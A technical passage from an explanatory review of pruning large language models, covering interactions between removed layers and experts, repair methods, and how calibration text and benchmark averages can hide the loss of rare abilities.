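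Their account also doesn't let us use the effects of single removals to predict those of joint removals. In models with two core neurons, weakening both affected more of the later units than weakening either one alone. At low doses, the response to weakening both was larger than the sum of the responses to weakening each one separately.

### Testing every combination of layers

Until recently nobody knew how far the usual ways of choosing which layers to remove were from the best possible choice, because nobody had tried all the combinations. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, made this feasible by grouping layers in pairs. Llama-3.1-8B then has 16 pairs, and there are 8,008 ways to remove six of them. The team tested every set of up to six pairs in three models and up to four in a larger one. Including a finer check on the smallest model, they measured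 the loss of about 53,000 pruned models on 16 WikiText passages of 256 tokens each.

To measure interactions in larger sets, they extended the formula for pairs. For three groups, the interaction is what remains of the joint cost after subtracting the three single costs and the three pairwise interactions, and the pattern continues for bigger sets. They also defined an *interaction share*, which compares the true cost of removing a set $S$ with the sum of its single costs:

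$$\text{interaction share} = \frac{\text{mean of } \left|\,c(S) - \sum_{i \in S} c(i)\,\right|}{\text{mean of } |c(S)|}.$$

Each mean covers all sets of a given size. On Qwen3-1.7B, the share rose from 21% with two groups removed to 50% with six removed. The last three columns of the table show how much higher perplexity is after deleting the best unbroken block of layers than after deleting the best set of the same size.

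| Model | Interaction share, 2 groups removed | Share at the most groups removed | Best block, 4 groups | 5 groups | 6 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 50% (6 groups) | +28% | +77% | +588% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 31% (6 groups) | +252% | +512% | +447% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7% | 25% (6 groups) | +34% | +76% | +190% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11% | 22% (4 groups) | +18% | not tested | not tested |

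Two opposite effects make up these shares. In each model, three to five groups, usually the earliest, were critical, meaning that removing any one of them more than doubled perplexity. Pairs of critical groups had large negative interactions because the model was already failing after one removal.

Among the other groups, the interactions were positive and faded with distance. The average interaction fell to about 37% of its value for every 2.9 layers of separation in Gemma and every 6.4 in Llama, and was close to zero beyond about ten layers. Interactions therefore add the most damage when the removed groups form a solid block, which has the most close neighbours. When four or more groups were removed, the best set in every model consisted of two or three separate runs with intact layers between them.

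The results also show that ranking groups by single removals can select a poor set to remove. Su and colleagues removed the four groups that did the least damage when removed alone. Perplexity was then 33% above the best possible on Qwen3-1.7B and 581% above it on Gemma. The groups that do the least damage alone tend to lie close together, so the ranking tends to select the combinations that interact most.

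Measuring pairs as well only partly solves the problem. Pairwise interactions explained 52% to 76% of the departure from additivity when three groups were removed, and interactions among larger sets grew as more groups were removed. A search that added up single and pairwise losses picked sets at least 189 times worse than the best ones, because large negative terms for critical groups made it underestimate the damage from removing several of them. Removing one group at a time and retesting the shortened model before each new choice worked much better. It found the best set at 13 of the 20 budgets, and its main weakness was that it couldn't restore a group it had removed too early.

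Why neighbouring layers interact is only partly understood. Su and colleagues tested whether later layers restore the missing contribution, the layer-level version of self-repair, and found only a weak link with the interactions. They also replaced each removed group's contribution with its average, which should have brought the stream closer to normal, but the interactions remained. Some evidence supports another explanation, that nearby layers compute similar things and can partly replace each other. That evidence was clear in two models, weak in a third and absent in Gemma.

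When the cuts are small, the loss from removing several components can be close to the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) found that adding the separate losses predicted the combined loss well enough to guide pruning in a family of transformers that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from images. The estimates became less accurate once many of the early layers were gone. These are vision models, but the pattern resembles the lower shares for two groups in the table.

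### A repair can change which layers to remove

A developer can try to patch the gap that removed layers leave. Su and colleagues used a method called ReplaceMe, which needs no training. Suppose a developer removes layers $a$ to $b$. In the last layer before the gap, the feed-forward block adds a vector $m$ to $y$, the rest of the stream. ReplaceMe finds a matrix $T$ such that

$$y + mT \approx h_b,$$

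where $h_b$ is the stream that the intact model would have after layer $b$. It chooses $T$ to make the squared error on a calibration set as small as possible, with a small penalty on large entries. In most models the developer can merge $T$ into the existing weights, so the repaired model is no bigger than the pruned one.

Because one matrix covers the whole gap, it absorbs much of the interaction among the layers it replaces, so there is much less reason to avoid solid blocks. With the repair, the best set became a single block, or a block and one more run. The table shows perplexity at the heaviest cuts for which Su and colleagues tested all the combinations.

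| Model and layers removed | Intact model | Best set without repair | That same set, repaired | Best set with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, 12 of 28 | 26.5 | 229.2 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B, 12 of 34 | 32.0 | 93.5 | 64.1 | 51.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 12 of 32 | 13.7 | 84.2 | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, 8 of 40 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 |

On Qwen3-14B, the set of layers that was best to remove without repair performed worse once repaired. Each repair matrix is designed for an otherwise intact network, but removing a set leaves several gaps. Choosing layers first and repairing them afterwards gave perplexity 5% to 33% higher than the best repaired set. ReplaceMe's own rule, which picks the block whose input and output are most alike, gave results 11% to 189% worse. Even on a fixed text, a component's importance therefore depends on what else the developer removes and on any repair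 made afterwards.

The repair weakens interactions but does not eliminate them. At the heaviest cut, the interaction share fell from 57% to 28% on Llama and from 66% to 52% on Gemma. The starting figures are higher than those in the earlier table, apparently because this comparison leaves out the critical groups. Su and colleagues recommend testing each candidate set after repair. A step-by-step search that did so came within 3.4% of the best repaired set in every case they could check.

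### Pairs of experts

In mixture-of-experts models, removals can also interact because two removed experts may both be missing from the sum of expert outputs for the same token. Tseng and colleagues built a pruning method, HOPE, that accounts for this. Most earlier methods, such as REAP, score each expert alone.

For one token in one layer, let $a_k = s_k \lVert \mathrm{E}_k(x') \rVert$ be the size of expert $k$'s contribution, which is the share the router gives it times the length of its output vector. If the router didn't pick the expert, $a_k = 0$. When a developer removes a set $P$ of experts, the missing contribution can't be longer than the sum of the $a_k$ in that set, because vectors may partly cancel but their sum is never longer than their combined lengths.

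The router then brings in replacements. It had ranked them lower, so their combined share is no larger than that of the experts they replace. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the longest to the shortest expert output in the layer, the replacements contribute at most $\rho$ times the same sum. The squared error from the swap therefore has an upper limit:

$$\text{error}^2 \le (1+\rho)^2 \Big(\sum_{k \in P} a_k\Big)^2.$$

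The factor in front doesn't depend on which experts the developer removes, so HOPE ignores it and tries to minimise the squared sum. Multiplying out the square produces the interactions:

$$\Big(\sum_{k \in P} a_k\Big)^2 = \sum_{k \in P} a_k^2 + \sum_{\substack{i,j \in P \\ i \ne j}} a_i a_j.$$

The matrix $F$ has one row and one column per expert, and its entry $F_{ij}$ is the average of $a_i a_j$ over the calibration text. The estimated damage from removing $P$ is the sum of all entries whose row and column both belong to $P$. The diagonal entry $F_{ii}$ is the estimated damage from removing expert $i$ alone. In this section's notation, the interaction of experts $i$ and $j$ is $2F_{ij}$.

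Suppose the calibration text has only two tokens. Experts A and B each contribute 1 to the first token only, and C contributes 1 to the second only. Removing any one expert gives an error of ½, so their individual scores can't show which pair is better to remove. Removing A and C gives an error of 1, while removing A and B gives an error of 2, because both losses fall on the same token and are added before being squared.

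HOPE follows the derivation except that it averages $a_i a_j$ only over the tokens for which the router picked both experts, so a pair that is rarely active together but contributes strongly still counts. It then looks for the set of experts of the required size with the lowest total, which takes one or two seconds per layer. When Tseng and colleagues set all off-diagonal entries to zero, the method picked the same experts as REAP, so any difference between the two comes from the pairwise terms.

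Those terms are large. In GLM-4.5-Air, which has 128 experts per layer, the average off-diagonal entry was 33% as large as the average diagonal entry. Removing 64 experts involves 64 diagonal entries and 4,032 off-diagonal ones, so if the removed experts were typical, the off-diagonal entries would contribute about 21 times as much to HOPE's estimate as the diagonal ones. For 13 experts, roughly a tenth of the layer, they would contribute about 4 times as much. HOPE should therefore help most when a developer removes many experts.

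Tseng and colleagues compared HOPE with four methods that score experts separately, using three models with 35 to 122 billion parameters. When 40% to 50% of the experts were removed, HOPE had an average rank of 1.58 among the five methods, and REAP came next with 2.42. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the model works as an agent over many steps, they tested removal rates of 10%, 25% and 50%. At 50%, HOPE beat REAP in every comparison, by an average of 2.8 points and a maximum of 6.1. Over all removal rates, HOPE's average rank was 2.07, and it came first in 39% of the conditions. At lower rates, a method that uses only the average size of each expert's output was a strong competitor.

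HOPE still simplifies the effect of deleting experts together. It uses the lengths of their outputs and ignores their directions, so all its interactions are positive or zero. Song and Zheng (2026), in *RAZOR*, show that the effects of several deletions can reinforce each other or cancel. In one of their examples, three experts have equal shares and output the single numbers 8, 3 and 10, which average 7. If no replacement comes in, deleting the expert with output 3 raises the average by 2, and deleting the one with output 10 lowers it by 1.5. Deleting both raises it by only 1. Deleting the expert with output 8 lowers the average by 0.5, but deleting it together with the one with output 10 lowers the average by 4, twice the sum of their separate effects.

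Song and Zheng's method scores each expert separately instead of trying to optimise the joint effect. It calculates exactly how the layer's output changes when one expert is removed, including the effect of that expert's replacement. Its average score over nine tasks was 2.12 to 5.59 points higher than REAP's in two models with 25% and 50% of experts removed. Part of REAP's disadvantage therefore seems to come from how it scores single experts. Song and Zheng didn't compare their method with HOPE, so it isn't clear which correction matters more.

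HOPE also treats each layer separately, so it doesn't account for cases where removing an expert from layer 10 does more damage because a related expert in layer 12 is gone. Su and colleagues measured interactions across layers, but only between whole layers in models without experts.

### Interactions that the chosen text doesn't reveal

Every $c$ value in this section is an average over some text. If a main component and its backup handle a task that the text never includes, then $c(i)$, $c(j)$ and $c(i,j)$ are all zero, and so is the interaction. Testing every combination on that text wouldn't reveal the loss. HOPE has the same limitation. If the router never picks two experts for the same token of the calibration text, HOPE sets $F_{ij}$ to zero and treats removing both as no worse than the two separate removals combined.

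The choice of calibration text affects which experts are removed, even between the two fairly similar sets that Tseng and colleagues used, programming exercises and software-repair transcripts. Of all the experts that HOPE removed with either set, it removed only about 60% with both. With different samples of the same kind of text, this overlap was above 95%. REAP was just as sensitive to the choice of text, so including pairs did not cause the sensitivity or reduce it.

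A comparison between HOPE and REAP shows how this can affect particular abilities. Tseng and colleagues used each method to remove half the experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with the programming exercises for calibration. The two pruned models had nearly the same average over eight benchmarks, 42.9 for HOPE and 43.0 for REAP. But HOPE scored 48.0 on a programming benchmark and REAP 28.5, while on MMLU HOPE scored 29.8 and REAP 50.2. The choice of method can therefore greatly change how much each ability declines. These results don't establish that HOPE generally protects the pairs that matter for programming at the expense of general knowledge, because it scored higher than REAP on both benchmarks when they used the transcripts for calibration.

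The clearest evidence comes from Su and colleagues, who removed 8 of Llama's 32 layers, using WikiText and the search that takes the repair into account to choose which ones. The repaired model had a perplexity of 22.6. Removing a block of late layers chosen by a much simpler rule, then repairing the model in the same way, gave a worse perplexity of 39.4. But on MMLU, the model with the better perplexity scored 27.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while the other scored 67.1%, almost as much as the intact model's 68.4%. The search had removed middle layers that hardly matter for predicting Wikipedia text but are needed for MMLU.

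When Su and colleagues ran the same search with MMLU questions in place of WikiText, it removed late layers and kept 67.6%. This supports what *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* suggests, that the calibration setup may matter more than the sophistication of the search. Su and colleagues used only English text and, apart from perplexity, measured only multiple-choice answers, so their 53,000 models provide no evidence about how layers interact when a model writes in Swahili.

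## How do pruning methods discard parts that only rare inputs need?

If a component matters for only one text in a thousand, a calibration set will probably contain few or no texts that need it. How much this lowers the component's importance score depends on the scoring formula.

### Scores for single weights

The simplest score is the size of the weight. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight that carries input $j$ to output $i$ of a matrix, magnitude pruning uses

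$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|$$

and zeroes the lowest-scoring weights. It needs no calibration text, so an unlucky choice of text can't mislead it. But a small weight can have a large effect if its input is large. Wanda therefore multiplies the two:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert, \qquad \lVert X_j \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_t X_{jt}^2},$$

where $X_{jt}$ is the value of input $j$ at token $t$ of the calibration set. Zeroing the weight changes output $i$ by $W_{ij}X_{jt}$ at each token, and the score combines these changes into one number by squaring them, adding them up and taking the root.

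Because the sum runs over all tokens, a rare input must be very large to give its weight a high score. Suppose the calibration set has 100,000 tokens and two weights of 0.1 feed the same neuron. The first weight's input is 1 on 20% of tokens, the second's is 10 on only 50 tokens (0.05%), and both are otherwise zero. The Wanda scores are 14.1 and 7.1, so Wanda removes the second weight first, although on those 50 tokens it contributes ten times as much as the first ever does. The second input would have to be 20 times as large as the first for the scores to tie, because it occurs 1/400 as often and the score grows with the square root of frequency. If an input is zero throughout the calibration text, all its weights score zero, however large they are.

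SparseGPT, the other standard method for single weights, also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for each removal. Its score is

$$S_{ij} = \frac{W_{ij}^2}{[(XX^\top)^{-1}]_{jj}}.$$

If the inputs are uncorrelated, this score is the square of Wanda's and gives the same ranking. If other inputs usually rise and fall with input $j$, the score is lower, because adjusting the weights on those inputs can compensate for the removed weight. Both the ranking and the adjustment are calculated from the calibration text, so the adjusted weights may compensate on common text but fail to on a rare input where the correlation doesn't hold.

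### Small weights and difficult tasks

In *Junk DNA Hypothesis*, Yin, Jaiswal and colleagues (2023) argued that small weights hold knowledge that difficult tasks need. They removed the smallest weights from models such as Vicuna-7B and tested them on progressively harder versions of a task. On MMLU, for instance, they reduced the number of solved questions in the prompt from five to three, one and then none. The model could lose up to 14% of its weights without a drop in score when the prompt had five solved questions, but not when it had none. They reported the same trend when a question had more answer options or when the model had to find the answer in a longer passage. The trend persisted with the pruning methods Wanda and SparseGPT, which tended to help more on easy tasks than on hard ones.

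Part of the trend may come from the measure used, which divides the fall in accuracy by the intact model's accuracy. If pruning reduced a model to guessing, its accuracy might fall from 70% to 50% on questions with two options and from 50% to 25% on questions with four. Those are relative drops of 29% and 50%, although the model has lost all its ability on the task in both cases. This objection applies mainly to the experiment that varied the number of options.

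### Calibration in the language of use

More recent evidence also suggests that these scores protect common features of text better than those needed for reasoning. In *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a developer who wants a model for one language should calibrate in that language. They pruned Llama 3 and Aya 23 models to 50% sparsity with Wanda and SparseGPT, calibrating on web text in seven languages, and repeated the pruning with five samples.

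For perplexity, the answer was yes. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Wanda.

| Language of the test text | Intact model | Pruned, English calibration | Pruned, calibration in the test language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| German | 10.7 | 19.3 | 16.8 |
| Russian | 9.2 | 18.3 | 15.0 |
| Arabic | 13.7 | 44.5 | 30.1 |
| Swahili | 11.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

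Calibrating in Swahili prevented much of the damage to Swahili and hardly affected English, where perplexity was 18.8 instead of 16.5. But pruning more than doubled perplexity in Arabic and Swahili even when the calibration text was in the language being tested.

On tests of knowledge, reading comprehension and common sense, calibrating in the target language gave no consistent advantage, and calibrating in another language sometimes gave a better score. Kurz and colleagues examined the insides of the pruned models and concluded that pruning keeps dominant features, such as those specific to a language, but loses subtler features that work across languages and support knowledge and reasoning. They trace part of this loss to the matrices that write the attention heads' output into the residual stream, where pruning did not reliably identify the essential weights.

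Wanda's formula makes this plausible. Swahili spelling and grammar affect nearly every token of a Swahili text, so the inputs that carry them have large norms. An input that becomes active only when the model has to combine two facts is rarely active in web text, whatever the language. However, most of the tests were multiple-choice, so a model calibrated in Swahili may well write better Swahili without scoring higher.

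### Scores for whole experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, rarity is easier to see, because the router either picks an expert for a token or doesn't. Let $T_k$ be the set of calibration tokens for which it picks expert $k$. The frequency score simply counts them:

$$S_k^{\text{freq}} = |T_k|.$$

Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, introduced a score that also takes account of what the expert outputs. It uses the quantity $a_k$ from the previous section, the router's share for the expert times the length of its output vector, and averages it over the tokens that use the expert:

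$$S_k^{\text{REAP}} = \frac{1}{|T_k|}\sum_{t \in T_k} a_k(t).$$

Dividing by $|T_k|$ rather than by the total number of tokens greatly affects the scores of rare experts. Suppose the calibration set again has 100,000 tokens. The router picks expert A for 20% of them, with a share of 0.1 and an output of length 2, so $a$ is 0.2. It picks expert B for 0.05% of them, with a share of 0.4 and an output of length 5, so $a$ is 2. The table compares four ways of scoring the two experts.

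| Score | Expert A | Expert B | Removed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 20,000 | 50 | B |
| REAP | 0.2 | 2 | A |
| Average of $a$ over all tokens | 0.04 | 0.001 | B |
| Sum of $a^2$ over all tokens | 800 | 200 | B |

REAP is the only one of the four that keeps B. The right choice depends on the model's purpose. Deleting A slightly changes one token in five, while deleting B greatly changes one token in 2,000. If the tokens affected by B belong to a programming language that the developer's customers use, B matters more than A.

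Pruning by frequency performs poorly in practice. Tseng and colleagues ran 54 comparisons of five scoring methods, and frequency came last in 43 of them, while REAP came last in 5. *Mosaic Pruning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested frequency on Mixtral-8x7B, a model with eight experts per layer. With four experts left in each layer, frequency pruning averaged 54.3 on seven general benchmarks, lower than the 55.4 for random deletion.

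REAP's average protects experts that are rarely used, but it can miss a rare function of an expert that is used often. If A also handled B's 50 tokens, with the same strong effect, A's REAP score would rise only from 0.2 to about 0.2045, because 20,000 ordinary tokens dilute the average, and A would remain near the bottom of the ranking. This case is probably common, since experts usually mix many unrelated functions. Pairwise scores such as HOPE also average over tokens, so they can dilute rare uses too.

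REAP also gives a score averaged over three tokens the same weight as one averaged over 20,000. If B was used for only three calibration tokens, and those were unusual, REAP could badly overrate or underrate it.

### Experts that the calibration text never uses

If the router never picks an expert for the calibration text, the expert's frequency is zero. Its REAP score, an average over the tokens routed to it, is zero divided by zero. A program that replaces this with zero will delete the expert first, and any higher score is a guess. A useless expert and one that is essential for a kind of text missing from the sample would leave the same calibration data, so no formula based on that data can tell them apart.

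This can happen even with a calibration set that looks large, because rare uses tend to cluster. Suppose B works only on one kind of document, such as legal contracts in Welsh, which makes up one in 2,000 documents. A random sample of 64 documents then has a 97% chance of containing none, however long the documents are. The developer would need about 6,000 documents for a 95% chance of including at least one. If B's tokens were instead spread evenly through all text, a sample of 100,000 tokens would almost certainly include some.

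### Keeping the generalists

Several methods look for the set of experts that best reproduces a layer's original output, rather than scoring each expert separately. They minimise the squared error over the whole calibration set, which corresponds to the last row of the table above if the deleted experts' outputs don't overlap and no other experts replace them. A also ranks above B by this measure.

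Each Mixtral layer has eight experts, so there are only 70 ways to keep four of them. Enumeration pruning tries them all on web text from C4 and keeps the best set. Hu and colleagues argue that this favours generalist experts, which contribute moderately to most text, over specialists, which contribute a great deal to a little of it.

The alternative, Mosaic Pruning, first keeps a few generalists by the same rule. It then sorts the calibration tokens into groups of similar tokens and measures how well each remaining expert, working alone, reproduces the layer's output in each group. Experts with similar strengths and weaknesses form a cluster, and the method keeps the expert in each cluster whose use is spread most unevenly over the tokens. If the router uses an expert equally on a share $f$ of tokens and never elsewhere, the measure of unevenness equals $\log_2(1/f)$, which gives 2.3 for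 expert A and 11.0 for expert B. But the measure leaves out the size of an expert's effect, so an equally rare expert that does nothing useful would score as highly as B.

The table shows their results on Mixtral. HumanEval and MBPP consist of short programming tasks, and the general average covers seven multiple-choice and yes-or-no benchmarks. The intact model's general average was 75.5.

| Experts kept | Method | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | General average |
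|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | Enumeration | 82.3 | 14.0 | 28.7 | 72.7 |
| 6 of 8 | Mosaic | 83.5 | 16.0 | 51.3 | 74.0 |
| 4 of 8 | Enumeration | 1.2 | 1.6 | 22.4 | 62.4 |
| 4 of 8 | Mosaic | 71.3 | 10.9 | 28.4 | 69.0 |

When enumeration pruning kept four experts per layer instead of six, the model's HumanEval score fell from 82.3% to 1.2%, or two of the 164 tasks. Mosaic Pruning also kept four per layer, and its model solved 71.3%. Four experts per layer were therefore enough to solve most of the tasks, and the score collapsed because of which four enumeration pruning kept.

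It is less clear whether the preference for generalists caused the collapse in coding. Enumeration pruning used C4 as its calibration text, while Mosaic Pruning used a mixture of several subjects, so Mosaic Pruning's better result could come from its selection rule, its text, or both. Hu and colleagues ran enumeration pruning on the mixed text as a control, and its general average hardly changed, from 72.73 to 72.79. But that control kept six experts and used only general benchmarks, so it does not test the condition in which coding collapsed.

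Hu and colleagues give no coding scores for the intact Mixtral, so we can't tell how much even the lighter pruning lowered them. Oddly, one model also solved 82% of one set of short Python tasks but 14% of another. The format of the prompts or the marking probably affected at least one of those scores. The pattern doesn't extend to every specialised skill. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the four-expert model from enumeration pruning scored 3.8 and the one from Mosaic Pruning scored 3.0, so both failed almost completely.

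### Mathematics text keeps mathematics

A cleaner test holds the method fixed and changes only the calibration text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *OMP-MoE* on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer. Their method selects experts to keep one at a time, each time adding the one that brings the sum of the kept outputs closest to the layer's original output on that text. It can keep more experts in some layers than in others.

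Li and colleagues removed half of a model's experts, using Wikipedia text for calibration. The average over eight general benchmarks fell only from 68.2% to 64.3%, but the score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, fell from 89.1% to 53.1%. Models compressed with five earlier methods scored between 0.5% and 23.6% on GSM8K. When Li and colleagues calibrated on math problems from another collection, the pruned model scored 89.8% on GSM8K, slightly higher than the intact model. It scored 89.6% on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, when they calibrated on programming text, compared with 93.3% before pruning.

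With the mathematics text, the choice of method hardly mattered, as REAP reached 89.5% and another method, EASY-EP, reached 88.8%. Half of this model's experts are therefore enough for school-level word problems if the developer keeps the right half, but the developer cannot identify that half using Wikipedia text.

Difficulty may not fully explain why pruning harms difficult tasks. GSM8K requires several steps of reasoning, yet performance on it held up after half the experts were removed, when the calibration text resembled the benchmark. This result doesn't refute Yin and colleagues, who studied small weights rather than experts, but it suggests that some of the apparent effect of difficulty comes from a mismatch between the task and the calibration text.

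Li and colleagues conclude that the calibration text affects which experts their method keeps. But each of these specialised tests scores a model only on the benchmark paired with its calibration text, so the results don't show what the model calibrated on mathematics lost elsewhere. There is reason to expect some loss, because Zhou and colleagues found that the most important neurons for one subject overlap only a little with those for another, so keeping one set leaves less room for the rest.

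They also propose a partial remedy, a version of their pruning method that calculates importance separately for each subject and rescales the results so that the subjects count equally. If a developer instead pools several kinds of text and adds up the contributions, the subject with the most text or the largest activations dominates. With a quarter of the neurons removed from GLM-4.7-Flash, the rescaled version scored an average of 2.91 points higher than REAP across eleven tasks. Some of that gain may come from removing single neurons inside experts, whereas REAP can remove only whole experts. The rescaling protects only subjects that the developer has thought to include.

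### Evidence that the calibration text matters little

Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*. They pruned gpt-oss-20b, which has 32 experts per layer, by searching for the set of experts that best reproduced each layer's output. The model scored best with about three quarters of its experts left, roughly matched the original with half, and declined quickly below that.

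One study found that more calibration text did not reliably help beyond a small number of samples. It also calibrated in English and tested the pruned models in English, Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. At moderate pruning, English calibration remained competitive in all seven languages. Under heavier pruning, the models calibrated in English got worse faster.

The kind of calibration text made a modest difference. Calibrating on competition mathematics instead of C4 raised the score on MathQA, a related test, from 38.9% to 40.8%, but lowered the score on the broader MMLU from 61.7% to 58.5%. Salim and colleagues recommend diverse text that resembles the model's training data.

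These findings can be reconciled with the others because Salim and colleagues tested the size of the calibration set only at a light cut, with 24 of the 32 experts left. The two methods that Hu and colleagues compared on Mixtral also had nearly the same HumanEval scores with six of eight experts left, and diverged only with four left. A light cut can be limited to experts that score poorly on almost any text, but a heavy cut has to remove some experts that are useful for something, and which ones it removes depends on the calibration text.

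Li and colleagues base their advice on sample size on an average, which can hide changes in individual scores. When they varied the number of Wikipedia samples from 16 to 256, the average over eight benchmarks stayed between 63.5% and 64.3%. But the MMLU score rose from 60.6% to 69.8%, while ARC-Challenge and BoolQ each fell by about three points. The extra samples would be useful to a developer who cares about the knowledge that MMLU tests.

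Salim and colleagues used four benchmarks: MathQA, GSM8K, MMLU and a multilingual relative of MMLU. Three are multiple-choice, and none tests programming, long documents or writing in a language other than English. All seven languages are widely used in writing, so the results are weak evidence about Swahili, for which Kurz and colleagues measured some of the worst perplexities after English calibration. All the pruned models in the comparison of texts also outscored the intact model on both tests, so the scores do not measure only how much of the model survived.

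Salim and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model, one pruning policy and benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. Their repeated runs changed the evaluation's random seed, so they are little help in estimating how much the scores would vary with a fresh calibration sample. The results are good evidence that a developer can use a small English sample to remove about a quarter of this model's experts without losing accuracy on similar tests. They can't establish that calibration is robust in general, because a rare ability could disappear without changing any of the four scores.

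## How large a loss can an average score hide?

A benchmark score is an average, so its fall after pruning depends on how many test items need the damaged ability as well as on how bad the damage is. Suppose we sort the items of a test into kinds, where kind $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the items and the model gets a share $A_k$ of them right. The accuracy on the whole test is then

$$A = \sum_k p_k A_k,$$

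and if pruning changes each $A_k$ by $\Delta A_k$, the accuracy changes by

$$\Delta A = \sum_k p_k\, \Delta A_k.$$

If pruning destroys one ability and changes nothing else, the average falls by at most $p$, the share of items that need that ability, because accuracy on those items can fall no further than from 1 to 0. In the earlier example of unit conversions, $p$ was 1%, so the average could fall by at most one percentage point. If the model also improves on other items, the average falls by less.

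### One request in a thousand

Suppose 1 in 1,000 user requests needs a particular ability, such as converting dates between two calendars, and the original model always gets these requests right. Pruning destroys the ability. The developer then tests the pruned model on 2,000 real requests chosen at random.

On average, two of those items need the ability, but the sample may contain none. The chance of that is

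$$(1 - 0.001)^{2000} \approx 0.135,$$

or 13.5%. In about one case in seven, then, the test cannot register the loss at all. If the sample does contain two such items, the score falls by 0.1 point, say from 80.0% to 79.9%. The standard error of a score of 80% on 2,000 items is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{2000}} \approx 0.009,$$

or 0.9 point, which is nine times the drop. A different random sample of 2,000 requests would probably have moved the score by more than the loss did. The developer would need 640,000 items for a drop of 0.1 point to equal two standard errors. Running both models on the same items and comparing their answers one by one removes much of this noise, but it doesn't help if no item needs the ability.

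If users send ten million requests a day, the loss affects 10,000 of those requests. The table repeats the calculation for rarer and more common abilities.

| Requests that need the ability | Expected items among 2,000 | Chance that no item needs it | Expected fall in accuracy | Requests affected per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | almost 0 | 1 point | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 13.5% | 0.1 point | 10,000 |
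| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 81.9% | 0.01 point | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 98.0% | 0.001 point | 100 |

Most importance scores give little weight to rare uses, so a heavily pruned model may have lost many rarely needed abilities. Losing twenty abilities, each needed for 1 request in 1,000, would lower accuracy by two percentage points. A developer who saw only the average could not distinguish this from a mild decline in all abilities.

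### What does a perfect result prove?

Suppose the developer counts new failures, meaning items that the original model gets right and the pruned model gets wrong, and finds none in $n$ items. If the true rate of new failures is $r$, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-r)^n$. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no failures satisfies

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

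If a model fails none of $n$ test items, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 2,000 items the bound is 0.15%, or 15,000 of the ten million daily requests, so a model could get every item right and still have the loss in the example. The developer would need 3,000 items with no failures to lower the bound to 1 in 1,000, and 30 million to lower it to one request a day. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces such bounds to statistical work from 1934 and 1983, and cites a 1993 finding that very small failure probabilities take very many trials to demonstrate.

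This bound applies to requests as a whole and is much too optimistic for a single rare ability. Drug researchers face the same problem when a side effect might occur only in one group of patients, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they can apply the rule to each age group or sex separately. In the calendar example, only two items may need the ability. If the pruned model gets both right, the exact upper bound on its failure rate for such requests is $1 - \sqrt{0.05}$, or 78%. (The shortcut $3/n$ works only for samples larger than about 30.) Thirty items written for calendar conversion, all answered correctly, would lower the bound to about 10%, which makes them much better evidence about this ability than 2,000 random requests.

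The rule also counts only failures that the test detects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises that when a study reports "no adverse effects", readers should ask how many patients the researchers studied and how thoroughly they looked. For a pruned model, thoroughness depends largely on how the answers are scored. Multiple-choice scoring would have recorded a success for the model that could no longer write the date of the Azores' discovery.

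### Rare in the test, or missing from it

This arithmetic assumes that the developer draws test items from the same mix of requests that users send. Few benchmarks are built that way. For an ability the test omits, such as Swahili in an English-only benchmark, $p$ is zero, so no number of items will reveal the loss. The rule of three doesn't help either, because its bound covers only the kinds of requests the test samples.

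Forecasting has the same limit. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce an unwanted behaviour, such as help with dangerous chemistry. By extrapolating from the highest of these probabilities, they could predict failures at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. This helps with rare behaviour, but there is no reason to expect the forecast to hold for kinds of query missing from the sample.

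*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) measured a loss in image classifiers that the usual test could not reveal. The networks sorted photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 classes. Pruning 90% of their weights lowered accuracy on the ordinary test photographs from 76.7% to 72.6%. On photographs with added random speckle, called impulse noise, pruning lowered accuracy from 42.2% to 25.3%. On photographs with altered brightness, the fall was much smaller, from 69.5% to 64.1%. Testing on more ordinary photographs would only have measured the four-point drop more precisely.

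### Images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagree

Hooker and colleagues also looked for the ordinary photographs on which pruning had changed the answer. Two networks trained from different random starting weights disagree about some images even if nobody prunes either of them. To separate the effect of pruning from this randomness, the team trained 30 unpruned networks and 30 networks at each level of sparsity. For each image $x$, they took the most frequent answer of each group, $m(x)$. They called the image a *pruning-identified exemplar*, or PIE, if

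$$m_{\text{pruned}}(x) \neq m_{\text{unpruned}}(x).$$

The definition of a PIE does not depend on the correct answer, so researchers can find PIEs in unlabelled data. Some PIEs are images that only the pruned networks classify correctly.

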